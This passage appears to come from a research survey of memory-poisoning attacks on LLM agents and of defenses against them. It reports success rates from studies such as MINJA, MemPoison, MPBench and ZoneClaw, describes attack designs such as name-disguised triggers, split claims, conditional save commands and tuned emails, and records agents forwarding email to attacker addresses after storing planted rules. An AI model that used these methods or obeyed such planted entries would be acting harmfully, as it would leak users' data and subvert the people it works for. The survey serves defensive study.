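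The agent then received 12 ordinary requests, such as cleaning data or preparing a report. For each request, its harness ran two searches, one by embedding and one by shared keywords, and combined the top three results from each, so a planted record had to reach the top three in only one search. Of the 48 records retrieved, 23 (47.9 percent) were planted. Planted records made up 9.1 percent of the store, so they were retrieved about five times as often as they would have been by chance.

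This figure measures only retrieval. Srivastava and He write that the agent went on to adopt unsafe shortcuts, but they don't report how often. The attacker's code also created the entire store, so the attacker chose the sound records that the planted ones competed with. And running code from a stranger's file is a more immediate problem for an agent than planted memories, since the code could do harm directly. Srivastava and He acknowledge that they used a small, handwritten set of records and that the attacker knew which files the agent would read.

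The test therefore gives little idea of how often such an attack would work in practice, but the idea behind the attack is relevant to offensive agents, because an agent that saves the techniques that got it into past targets would similarly tend to copy them. A defender might not need to plant any instructions. If a decoy could make a useless technique appear to succeed, the agent would write the false record itself, though Srivastava and He did not test this.

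### Stores full of legitimate records

The main objection to these attacks is that researchers often test them on nearly empty memories. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated MINJA on a health-records agent to test it when the memory already held genuine records. They used one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the attack, and the harness retrieved three records at a time.

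With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. When Sunil and colleagues put six genuine records in the memory before the attack, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 6.67 percent on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama. Increasing the number of attack questions from two to four made no significant difference.

Genuine records can weaken an attack both when an agent retrieves records and when it acts on them. On GPT-4o-mini, the injection rate fell from 100 to 26.67 percent, which Sunil and colleagues attribute to the agent retrieving genuine records in place of planted ones. On Llama, the injection rate stayed close to 100 percent, but the model followed the correct examples when it answered.

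The attack succeeded more often when the agent retrieved more records. With five records, the success rate rose to 20 percent on GPT-4o-mini and 13.33 percent on Llama, and with ten it reached 38 percent and 27.27 percent. The six genuine records and four attack questions total ten, so at that setting the agent could probably retrieve the whole memory. Even then, the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded less often than with an empty memory.

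Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard to carry out on a real hospital system with millions of records, which is somewhat more than their experiment supports. Six records were enough to defeat most attacks, which suggests relevance mattered more than quantity. As in the payroll example, a store could hold millions of records about other patients and still have few that compete with a planted record about the targeted patient. They also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This favors genuine questions that mention only the right patient number, and a search by meaning may rank records differently.

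Dong and colleagues had run a similar test in their original paper, raising the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100. On MIMIC-III, attack success fell from 68.9 to 31.1 percent. It fell only from 98.9 to 97.8 percent for the shopping agent and stayed above 80 percent on the other hospital database. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar from one patient to the next, so genuine records about other patients can rank close to the planted ones. The objection therefore applies much more to some kinds of task than to others.

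Attackers can also design a planted record to be retrieved from a store that holds many others. AgentPoison worked in a store of 23,000 experiences because its trigger moved the request's embedding away from nearly all of them. Zang and colleagues used their own test agents to tune their text for three steps at once, so that an agent would save it, retrieve it and act on it. When they raised the number of harmless records from 100 to 3,000, retrieval fell from 99 to 77 percent in the worst case, but the attack still worked 59 to 69 percent of the time.

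However, when Yang and colleagues first put harmless conversations in memory, their untuned text became less effective on every system. Existing records seem to defend fairly well against text written without much knowledge of the memory, but poorly against text that an attacker has tuned.

A network's defender would probably have less opportunity to tune anything, but a planted note might compete with fewer genuine records. An offensive agent may have thousands of records about common software and none about a particular company's servers, so a note about those servers would have little competition while the agent was working on that network. The agent would be less likely to retrieve the note on its next target, where its tasks would involve different machines. To affect later engagements, a note would have to concern something the targets have in common, and the agent is likely to have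 the most genuine records about those subjects.

### Retests on newer memory systems and models

The original attacks were fairly fragile. Several current memory systems have a model extract and reword the important facts before storing them, and *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentPoison and MINJA against three such systems. The tests used personal, medical and financial assistants, each starting with 2,000 harmless records. The attacker could only converse with the agent, so AgentPoison lost its direct write access. The table gives the range of attack success across the three assistants.

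| Memory | AgentPoison | MINJA | Wang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, stored word for word | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

AgentPoison failed because its trigger has no real connection to the harmful content. Memory systems might discard the trigger as noise, store it in a separate entry, or reword it so that later requests no longer matched it. MINJA relies on a chain of reasoning, which these systems often shortened or split up.

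Rewording also explains why two tests of AgentPoison disagree. Chen and colleagues found that the attack still worked 50 to 62 percent of the time when another model rephrased the user's requests. Wang and colleagues also rephrased the entries before storage, and the attack's success rate fell to zero.

The paper's own attack, also called MemPoison, gets around these problems. It disguises the trigger as the name of a person, place or organization, because models tend to keep names intact when they summarize. It also puts the trigger and the harmful content in a sentence where each depends on the other, so that the memory system stores them together. The attack on Mem0 failed completely without that sentence. When the sentence was included, a single planted record still ranked first in more than 95 percent of triggered searches after the store had grown to 7,000 harmless records.

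Wang and colleagues also tested the attack on newer models. When separate memory software decided what to store, the attack succeeded 85 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 88 percent on Claude Opus 4.6. When Claude made that decision itself, in an assistant called Hermes Agent, the rate was 12 percent. Claude was much better at refusing to save the planted text than at ignoring it once it was in memory.

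Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, retested all three older attacks, writing every record through the agent's normal memory process. They used AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks that require tools, and τ³-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service. The table shows how often tasks that succeeded with a clean memory failed with a planted record.

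| Model and tasks | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemoryGraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 2.5% | 13.6% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o, τ³-bench | 60.0% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, AgentDojo | 5.0% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, τ³-bench | 41.7% | 43.3% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, AgentDojo | 11.8% | 5.7% | 14.6% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, is the only recent model tested. It resisted MINJA and MemoryGraft better than GPT-4o did, but it did no better against AgentPoison. The type of task made a bigger difference than the model. The τ³-bench figures have a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points. MemoryGraft's figures cover only the kinds of memory that suit that attack, so comparisons with the other two are unreliable.

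A success rate can hide how much harm an attack does. Zou and colleagues therefore also measured the average change in task errors,

$$\text{CMR}=\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{planted}}-L_{\text{clean}}\right]$$

where $L$ is the share of a task's requirements that the agent fails to meet, and CMR stands for "counterfactual memory regret". For AgentPoison on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the result was −0.069, so the agent made slightly fewer errors with the planted record than without it. The 2.5 percent in the table counts tasks that went from success to failure and ignores those that went the other way. On τ³-bench, the same attack raised errors by 0.204.

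Zou and colleagues then designed MemHarm, an attack meant to do as much damage as possible. It changes up to three details in an otherwise plausible note. For example, a note that large refunds need a supervisor's approval might become a note that a certain account already has that approval. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 62.5 percent of the time and raised errors by 0.611. To choose the changes, the attacker runs up to 800 paired trials on copies of the agent. A defender could do this only if they knew roughly what software the intruder was using.

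Results for other recent attacks are mixed. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) found GPT-5 more resistant than earlier models. It also cites Trojan Hippo, an attack that plants memories through a crafted email. Trojan Hippo worked 85 to 100 percent of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini when its designers tuned it to the target. Without further tuning, it worked 70 percent of the time on GPT-5 with a retrieval store.

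The *MemPoison* benchmark (2026), which is separate from Wang and colleagues' attack of the same name, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. With no defenses, planted memories moved between 54.67 and 66.87 percent of responses toward the attacker's goal. Entries from tool results or other agents consistently did more damage than entries from the user's own messages. Offensive agents rely on tool results to learn about the networks they attack.

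## Hermes Agent and OpenClaw: how often planted entries are stored and acted on

Hermes Agent and OpenClaw are open-source harnesses that anyone can connect to a language model. People mostly use them as personal assistants, but intruders have also used Hermes Agent in real operations. Agents in both harnesses save notes without being asked. Several 2026 studies measured how often a stranger's text gets into agents' notes and what the agents do with it later.

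### How each harness keeps memory

Hermes keeps two short files. According to *Persistent Memory*, documentation from its developer, Nous Research, one holds up to 2,200 characters of the agent's notes, usually 8 to 15 entries, and the other holds up to 1,375 characters about the user. When a session starts, the harness copies both files into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context window. That copy stays fixed until the session ends, so a note the agent saves mid-session enters the file at once but reaches the system prompt only in the next session.

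A planted entry in these files doesn't have to outrank anything in a search, but it may not last because the files are small. When a new note would exceed the size limit, the memory tool returns an error, and the agent must shorten or delete older entries before trying again.

The documentation lists what the agent should save, including facts about its environment and techniques that worked. One sample entry gives a server's address, its login port and the location of its key. An agent used for hacking would need much the same notes. After a reply, a background process may also review the conversation and add memories or update skills. By default, none of these changes needs the user's approval.

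OpenClaw can keep far more notes, but it loads only some of them. OpenClaw's *Memory Overview* describes one file of long-term memories and a separate file of notes for each day. The harness loads the long-term file and the notes from today and yesterday at the start of every direct-message session. The agent has to call a search tool to read older notes, so it may never see an entry planted in last month's notes. It is as likely to see an entry in the long-term file as it would be in Hermes.

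### MPBench

Dash and colleagues compared the two harnesses with a benchmark called MPBench. They ran both on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with default settings. They first identified four routes by which text reaches long-term memory:

1. The agent reads a command to save something and obeys it.
2. The system prompt tells the agent to save anything useful, and the agent decides that something it has read qualifies.
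3. The harness compacts a long session, and the summary includes outside text.
4. The agent turns a finished task into a skill. Of the two harnesses, only Hermes does this in MPBench.

They also listed nine weaknesses that leave these routes open. Two are in the model, which can't reliably distinguish instructions from data or keep track of where a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules for what to save and contain no instruction for the summarizer to leave out untrusted text.

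The other five are in the harness. All sources share one context window, an outsider can supply enough text to trigger compaction, and nothing checks ordinary entries or new skills before the harness stores them, although Nous Research's documentation describes a scan of new memory entries for known attack patterns. Hermes also lets the agent revise a skill after using it. If a planted step causes no error, the agent may treat it as proven and build later steps on it. MPBench checks only one later session, so it doesn't measure how this effect develops over several sessions.

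The benchmark has six kinds of attack. A direct command tells the agent to save something. A conditional command takes effect only if the user then gives an ordinary reply such as "yes", as in Rehberger's attack on Gemini. Repetition puts the same claim in several places so that the summarizer treats it as important. The other three contain no command. One makes a false claim, one describes a past success that never happened, and one leads the agent to include a harmful step in a new skill.

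Each of the 3,240 test cases put one attack into material that the agent processed, such as a file or an email. After the session, a second model checked whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's instruction in any wording. The attack success rate is the share of cases where it did. The agent then received a related request in a new session, and the second model checked whether the response followed the planted entry. The retrieval success rate (RSR) is the share of cases with a successful write in which it did, so it combines recall and action in one figure.

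| Attack | Hermes: stored | Hermes: RSR | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 42.67% | 86.33% | 18.25% | 44.23% |
| Conditional command | 76.00% | 92.76% | 67.89% | 13.79% |
| Repetition | 85.17% | 69.86% | 45.10% | 11.31% |
| False fact | 64.50% | 42.12% | 8.33% | 5.93% |
| Invented past success | 73.33% | 35.45% | 31.67% | 11.72% |
| Harmful skill | 58.33% | 61.67% | not applicable | not applicable |
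| **Average** | **66.67%** | **64.70%** | **34.25%** | **17.40%** |

Hermes stored about twice as many planted entries as OpenClaw, and its stored entries were nearly four times as likely to affect the later response. Planted entries were both stored and affected the later response in about 43 percent of cases on Hermes and 5 percent on OpenClaw, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results.

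Dash and colleagues attribute the difference in storage to Hermes saving more freely and to its 2,200-character limit, which they describe as a threshold for compaction. Nous Research says this is the maximum size of the notes file and that memory does not compact automatically. The agent has to condense its own notes when the file is full, which might have a similar effect, but it is uncertain whether the limit helps explain the difference.

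They attribute the difference in RSR to Hermes loading its memory automatically, while an OpenClaw agent has to search. An OpenClaw agent does have to search for older notes, but according to OpenClaw, the long-term file and two days of notes load without a search in direct-message sessions. The explanation therefore holds only if the tests used another kind of session or a version of OpenClaw that behaved differently.

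The averages also come from a single model. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers placed the hostile text next to the user's request and labeled it as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it. They present this as a controlled approximation of real use.

### One tuned email on three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller gap between the harnesses when they used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, and text tuned for memory injection. They trained a language model to write attack emails by testing its drafts on a simulated agent. Each real agent then received one of these emails among harmless ones in its inbox. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no sign of it in its reply, and acted on it in a later session.

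When the harness checked the inbox on a schedule, with no user present, the attack succeeded in 87.5 percent of 56 test cases on OpenClaw, 82.1 percent on Hermes and 80.4 percent on NanoClaw, a third harness. When a user asked the agent to check the inbox, the success rate fell to 75.0 percent on OpenClaw and 51.8 percent on Hermes. The Hermes agent still stored 92.9 percent of the planted memories in that setting, but its replies revealed the attack more often.

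How the researchers tuned the emails probably explains part of the contrast with MPBench. During training, an email received only a fifth of the normal storage score if the agent saved the false memory in notes it would later have to search. The finished emails were therefore likely to get the false memory saved in files that load every session, where OpenClaw's selective loading gives no protection. The model and the test cases also differed, so the two studies can't show how much of the gap each factor explains.

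The high success rates partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues chose their test cases. They wrote 200 cases, placed each false memory directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed its behavior. The test set therefore excludes memories that this agent would have stored and then ignored.

Across six models, the attack planted memories about cybersecurity about as easily as other memories, but the agents acted on noticeably fewer of them. The researchers attribute this to safety training, which sometimes makes a model resist advice that would weaken security. An offensive agent might not show the same resistance, because its operator needs a model that will break into systems.

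### Storage, recall and use on six models

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka and colleagues compared models instead of harnesses. They planted false memories about the user through realistic documents, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 of the 700 cases, they tried to change how the assistant talked or what it believed, and in the other 200 they tried to change how it used tools.

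The storage tests used two arrangements. In one, the model decided what to save by calling a memory tool. In the other, a separate memory manager read the conversation and decided what to save.

For the later stages, the researchers mixed planted entries with harmless ones, so that a model that rarely stored such entries still faced as many of them as the others did. Half of the new requests were related to the planted entry. A separate model chose which memories to recall. The tool-use tests ran in a simulated environment built on OpenClaw.

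The table covers the cases about tool use. The last two columns count only sessions in which the planted entry had reached the model's context window.

| Model | Stored by the model | Stored by a manager | Acted on: related request | Acted on: unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 60% | 6% |
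| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 80% | 11% |

(For Claude, the text of the paper gives 15 stored entries out of 200, which would be 7.5 percent.)

The models differed far more in what they stored than in how they acted on stored entries. Claude refused to store nearly all the planted memories about tools, but it acted on 60 percent of those supplied to it directly. It would lose most of its protection if something else, such as another model sharing the same memory, wrote the entry.

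The subject of the entry also mattered. GPT-5.4 acted on 83 percent of recalled entries about tools but only 42 percent of those about conversation, such as the user's tastes or opinions. Claude was more easily influenced by conversation entries, storing 64.2 percent of them and acting on 69 percent of those it recalled.

Recall depended almost entirely on whether the request was related to the planted entry. In the tool cases, the recall model selected the entry for 94 to 98 percent of related requests and 13 to 18 percent of unrelated ones. With all the stages combined, related requests led to the attacker's intended action in 3.0 to 66.0 percent of tool cases, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, the rate never exceeded 5.0 percent.

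In their conference abstract, Pulipaka and colleagues describe the 60 to 89 percent in the table as a share of successfully stored memories. It is actually a share of recalled memories, although the difference is small for related requests.

The separate manager stored fewer planted entries for every model. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite with Claude Opus 4.6, whose memory was much easier to poison when separate software decided what to keep. Whether a separate manager makes poisoning easier or harder probably depends on its prompt and on which of the two systems the attacker's text was written for.

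Pulipaka and colleagues also tested models in setups normally used with other companies' models, which changed how documents appeared, how the memory tool worked and where the prompt marked text as untrusted. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in the setup designed for GPT models but less in those designed for Claude and Gemini. Claude stayed fairly resistant to the tool cases even in more permissive setups, which the researchers take as a sign of its safety training.

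The researchers repeated some attacks by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of 25 planted memories, and Kimi stored 22. Claude's score differs from the table because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked. The check therefore shows that the attacks carry over to real products, but it doesn't measure how often a new one would succeed.

### Unrelated work between planting and use

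An entry planted in one operation might have to last through much other work before it has any effect. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tested this on OpenClaw and Claude Code. They hid a rule, such as inviting an outside address to every new calendar event, inside quiz questions. In a later session, they gave the agent an ordinary task to which the rule applied.

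Across three Chinese models, OpenClaw stored the rule in 73.7 percent of cases and Claude Code in 66.9 percent. Claude Code was more likely to act on the rule later, doing so 81.7 percent of the time compared with 55.5 percent for OpenClaw. Since Claude Code acted on the rule more often than it stored it, the later trials must have started from memories that already held the rule.

The harness made a large difference even when the model stayed the same. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max followed the stored rule in 30.8 percent of trials on OpenClaw and 70.0 percent on Claude Code. Its behavior on Claude Code also changed once the rule was in memory, as it had leaked data in only 6.4 percent of trials in the session where it first read the hostile text.

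To test persistence, Huang and colleagues had the agent answer questions about harmless documents before giving it the task that should activate the rule. They tested only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows how often the agent followed the rule after zero, one, three or five harmless tasks. The bottom row is the average of the eight settings.

| Later task | Harness | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
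| Calendar | Claude Code | 96.7% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Calendar | OpenClaw | 90.0% | 83.3% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Email | Claude Code | 93.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Email | OpenClaw | 36.7% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Shared document | Claude Code | 83.3% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Shared document | OpenClaw | 73.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| Form | Claude Code | 86.7% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
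| Form | OpenClaw | 83.3% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| **Average** | | **80.4%** | **73.3%** | **70.4%** | **66.7%** |

A modest overall weakening is more likely than none, because the figures for all eight settings were lower after five harmless tasks than at the start, and two fell sharply. Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no general decline, because several settings rose and fell irregularly. But the figures move in steps of one-thirtieth, which suggests 30 trials each, so the smaller changes in individual settings could easily be chance.

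Five quiz tasks are also a mild test, because they were unrelated to the planted rule and probably left few notes that could compete with it. In Yang and colleagues' longer test, the harmless conversations already in memory reduced recall far more on one memory system.

The format of the hostile text also affected storage. OpenClaw stored the rule in 99.4 percent of cases when it arrived as plain text in the conversation, 67.2 percent when it was in a PDF and 54.5 percent when it was in an image. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent usually has to open PDFs and images with a tool, which makes the harness more likely to mark the content as untrusted. An offensive agent gets nearly everything it knows about a network through tools, so the lower figures are probably closer to how often it would store a planted rule.

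### When a stored rule has no visible effect

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* examines models that store a planted rule but don't appear to act on it. It tested 29 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in four separate sessions. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up the company's compliance rules and save any it found. Two of the three documents available were hostile, and both named an outside email address. One, written as a compliance memo, told staff to copy all outgoing email to that address. Two ordinary sessions followed. In the fourth session, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update.

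The user had asked the agent to save rules, which made storage easy, so this design tells us little about how often an agent would save such a memo unprompted. It is better suited to measuring what the agent does once the memo is stored.

Most models ran ten times and four ran 40 times. Seven models sent the email to the outside address in at least nine runs out of ten, and eleven others did so in some runs. Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 sent it in one run out of ten, but its successor GPT-5.1 sent it in all ten.

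The remaining eleven never sent it, for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 did not save the rule and usually explained that it was declining. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 saved the outside address in a few runs, but only in warnings about a suspicious document. A hacking agent that did this would leave its operator a note that the network's owner had tried to mislead the agent. GPT-5.6-Luna called the memory tool in all ten runs but never saved the address. When Yang and colleagues used the same model, however, their memory systems mostly stored the planted text. A content filter stopped Claude Opus 5 before it reached the decision.

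Three models stored the address but sent nothing to it in 40 runs each. This does not show that a model can hold a planted rule safely, because the user had asked only for a draft and supplied no project news, and the three models sent almost no email to anyone. A follow-up test therefore supplied three pieces of news and asked the agent to send the update to the team.

| Model | Address in memory, first test | Sent to it, asked to draft | Sent to it, asked to send |
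|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 (comparison) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |

In the follow-up, GPT-5.4 went from never following the rule to always following it. It hadn't followed the rule earlier because it had lacked the opportunity, so a planted entry that has had no effect so far may still take effect when the right task comes up. The follow-up changed both the news and the request to send, so it can't show which mattered more. It was also designed after the first results came in.

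Whether GPT-5.6-Sol and Haiku acted on a stored note seems to have depended on its wording. When the note was a plain instruction to forward email, the agent followed it in 11 of 17 runs. When the note asked for verification first, contained a warning or didn't mention the address, the agent followed it in none of 23 runs. This is a correlation, but it fits the observation in *Manufactured Confidence* that memory products often remove the caveats that would make an agent hesitate.

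In a separate test, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1 each followed the rule in all 50 runs without reopening the original memo in the last session, so the memory entry alone was enough for the attack to succeed.

An earlier version of *Injection-Execution Dissociation* reported much lower rates because a bug in its memory tool discarded the rule and kept only a label. When the researcher reintroduced the bug, GPT-5.1 went from following the rule in all ten runs to following it in none, so the earlier low rates were not evidence of caution in the model.

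### Which results cover planted facts

Most of these figures are for planted instructions. Huang and colleagues planted conditional rules, and *Injection-Execution Dissociation* used a forwarding rule presented as company policy. Pulipaka and colleagues planted claims about the user, but many work as standing instructions, such as the claim that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain server. Zhang and colleagues used both false facts and false preferences, and their headline rates combine the two.

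Of these studies, only MPBench lists facts and commands separately in its main results. On Hermes, agents stored 64.50 percent of false facts and 42.67 percent of direct commands, but they acted on stored facts about half as often as on stored commands. Overall, they stored and later acted on about 27 percent of planted false facts and 37 percent of planted commands. On OpenClaw, they did so for about 0.5 percent of false facts and 8 percent of commands.

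Even MPBench's facts are close to instructions. One example is a network guide stating that staff should normally re-enter their passwords at a certain website. The judging model also counted an entry as stored only if it carried the attacker's intended instruction. None of these rates directly measures the effect of a plain false statement, such as the wrong location for a company's backups.

The invented past success is closer to what an offensive agent would record after trying a technique on a decoy. On Hermes, agents stored such records in 73.33 percent of cases and later followed 35.45 percent of those, or about 26 percent overall. In MPBench, however, the agent only read about the success in a file and did not see it happen.

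## Filtering, labelling and isolating memory

Saving nothing from outside would protect an agent from memory injection, but the agent would also forget the server addresses, deadlines and working methods it read about. Defenses therefore have to let outside content into memory while limiting the harm it can do. They can screen text before the harness stores it, record where each entry came from, rank entries by trust at recall, or check actions based on stored entries. If these defenses fail, someone has to repair the memory.

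### Screening text before storage

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested the screen in Aegis, open-source memory software from Karunanidhi's own company. Aegis checks the format of each new entry, looks for passwords and other secrets, matches known injection phrases, and has a language model classify entries from untrusted sources. The full screen caught 83.2 percent of a set of indirect prompt injections. It also flagged 3.5 percent of harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks, while two dedicated detectors flagged 42.8 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 1.5 percent, which is the figure for a version without the language model. That version caught only 62 percent of the injections.)

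The screen did not stop plain false statements. Karunanidhi tested it with LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about a user's past chats. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short exchanges that gave a wrong answer, such as 15 Spotify playlists for a user who has 20. The screen refused none of these 360 exchanges, which made up 1.2 percent of the memory, and the share of questions the agent answered correctly fell from 85 to 30 percent. The attacker had the advantage of knowing the questions in advance, and a false entry ranked first for every question.

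Karunanidhi argues that a better detector wouldn't help, because the wording doesn't reveal the error, as with the false software mirror. A screen that checks claims against a trusted database might do better. Sunil and colleagues, whose own trust scores failed, suggest adding such a check. In one setup, their agent rejected every candidate entry, including the harmless ones. In another, it accepted 54 planted entries that had perfect trust scores.

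An attacker can also spread a claim over several entries. *MemPoison* gives the example of three remarks: a company has two deployment environments, the new one is faster, and the new one is at a certain address. Each is plausible, but together they send the agent to the attacker's server. In the benchmark, write-time checks stopped many single harmful entries but often missed split claims, as well as rules that stayed inactive until a particular task came up. A check strict enough to catch the three remarks would also block ordinary notes about servers.

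### Recording where an entry came from

The harness can label a memory entry by its source without judging whether the entry is true. It marks the user's words as trusted and text from web pages or tools as untrusted, regardless of content. Trust scores based on wording are easier to manipulate. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a confident-sounding injection received a high score, so its method gives each entry the lower of a content score and a source score.

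Labels can become inaccurate when agents rewrite what they read. If an agent summarizes a web page in its notes, the harness may treat the summary as the agent's own work. Unit 42's attack on Amazon Bedrock relied on such a summary. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes the untrusted source as "laundered" and argues that the harness must tie each entry to its original source when writing it, so that no later summary can make the entry more trusted. According to Karunanidhi, Louck's method stopped every attack in its tests without blocking legitimate tasks.

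### Ranking entries by trust

Aegis also uses source labels at recall. It ranks each entry $m$ for a request $q$ by a weighted sum (other terms, such as age, are left out here):

$$\text{score}(m)=w_s\,\text{sim}(q,m)+w_t\,\tau(m)$$

The trust value $\tau$ is 0 for an untrusted source and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. A trusted entry therefore ranks above a planted one as long as the planted entry's similarity exceeds its own by less than $0.7\,w_t/w_s$.

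With Aegis's default weights ($w_s=0.60$, $w_t=0.15$), the limit was 0.175. The false entries had a lead of 0.32 because they reused the wording of the questions. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the limit to 0.544. The table shows the share of questions the agent answered correctly.

| Contents of memory | No trust ranking | Shipped weights | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
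| False entries are the only untrusted content | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False entries plus many harmless untrusted ones | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| No false entries, but the answers came from untrusted sources | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

The shipped weights made no detectable difference. The changed weights helped when the untrusted content was worthless, although the 70 percent figure makes them look better than they are, because the ranking also removed harmless entries that might have distracted the agent. When the answers came from untrusted sources, the agent retrieved none of them and nearly always said it didn't know. An offensive agent's notes about a network would be close to this extreme.

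Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work in a sum like this. That conclusion goes beyond the two settings tested, since a limit just above 0.32 might have stopped these false entries and still let some useful ones through. But an attacker who tuned the wording could probably get a larger lead.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes DREAM, a system that lowers the rank of individual entries instead of whole sources. DREAM adds slight random noise to each entry's embedding and gradually reduces the weight of entries that react abnormally. On a health-records agent, it cut the success of trigger-based attacks by more than 95 percent. The test for abnormal entries uses only embeddings, so a false fact worded like an ordinary note would probably pass.

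### ZoneClaw and checks on actions

*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent remember outside claims but stops it from acting on them until they pass a check. It divides OpenClaw's memory into three zones. The policy zone holds rules written by the user, which no agent can edit. The trusted zone holds facts and procedures the agent may act on, and the untrusted zone holds outside claims along with their sources.

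Four processes share the work:

- The Observer reads outside content and records claims in the untrusted zone. It can't send messages or take other outward actions.
- The Gatekeeper compares those claims with the policy and trusted zones, and decides which ones to promote to the trusted zone.
- The Planner breaks the user's request into smaller tasks without reading the untrusted zone.
- The Executor carries out those tasks, also without reading the untrusted zone.

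The researchers tested four attacks. A fake IT notice told the agent to blind-copy its outgoing email to an outside address, and a chat post asked it to repeat leadership updates in a second channel. A forum answer claimed that a product's documentation had moved to a new site, and a marketplace listing named a false place to buy air filters. Each source of planted text also supplied harmless facts that the agent would need later, so a defense that refused all outside content would cause the agent to fail the user's task.

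Ma and colleagues compared ZoneClaw with four other defenses. They adapted these defenses to this setting, and the original versions might do better. Watcher reviews each write to memory. PrivSep separates the process that reads outside content from the one that acts. ClawGuard checks tool calls against rules derived from the task. MELON predicts which calls the agent would make without the user's request and blocks them, on the assumption that they come from hidden instructions.

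The table gives the results on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack columns show how many of 30 attempts succeeded. In the documentation and marketplace cases, a successful attack also counts as a failed task.

| Defense | Blind copy | Chat copy | Documentation | Marketplace | Tasks completed (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 28 | 30 | 18 | 71 |
| Watcher | 8 | 26 | 22 | 26 | 67 |
| PrivSep | 1 | 22 | 21 | 16 | 67 |
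| ClawGuard | 0 | 28 | 29 | 15 | 66 |
| MELON | 18 | 27 | 29 | 23 | 67 |
| ZoneClaw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 114 |

ClawGuard's results show the limits of checking actions. It stopped every blind copy, where the outside address looked odd, but almost none of the chat copies, which went to a channel that looked internal. Reading one documentation site instead of another doesn't look unsafe.

Across four models, ZoneClaw reduced successful attacks from 372 to 6 out of 480, and the agent completed 458 of the later tasks. All six successes were documentation attacks on Qwen3.7-Plus. ZoneClaw isolated the planted claims rather than discarding them. On Claude, the untrusted zone still held them in 119 of 120 trials, but the Gatekeeper promoted none.

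The researchers also designed two attacks with full knowledge of ZoneClaw. One included forged evidence that the company had approved the new email procedure, and the other split the procedure across two emails. Both failed in all 15 trials. Ma and colleagues explain that the Gatekeeper accepts support for a claim only from zones the attacker can't write to.

That rule probably isn't the whole explanation. In a separate test, the Gatekeeper promoted three harmless facts, including a project codename and a travel code, in all 30 trials, although trusted memory presumably contained nothing to confirm them. The researchers say the Gatekeeper judges a claim by the request it contains, and all four of their attacks contained requests for a new procedure or a new source. A false travel code contains no request, so the Gatekeeper might well promote it too, but they did not test this.

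The prototype also enforces the separation through each process's instructions, tool permissions and software hooks rather than the operating system's access controls. The results therefore show how the design affects the agent's behavior, but not how well the separation would withstand an attempt to break out.

### The cost when nobody is attacking

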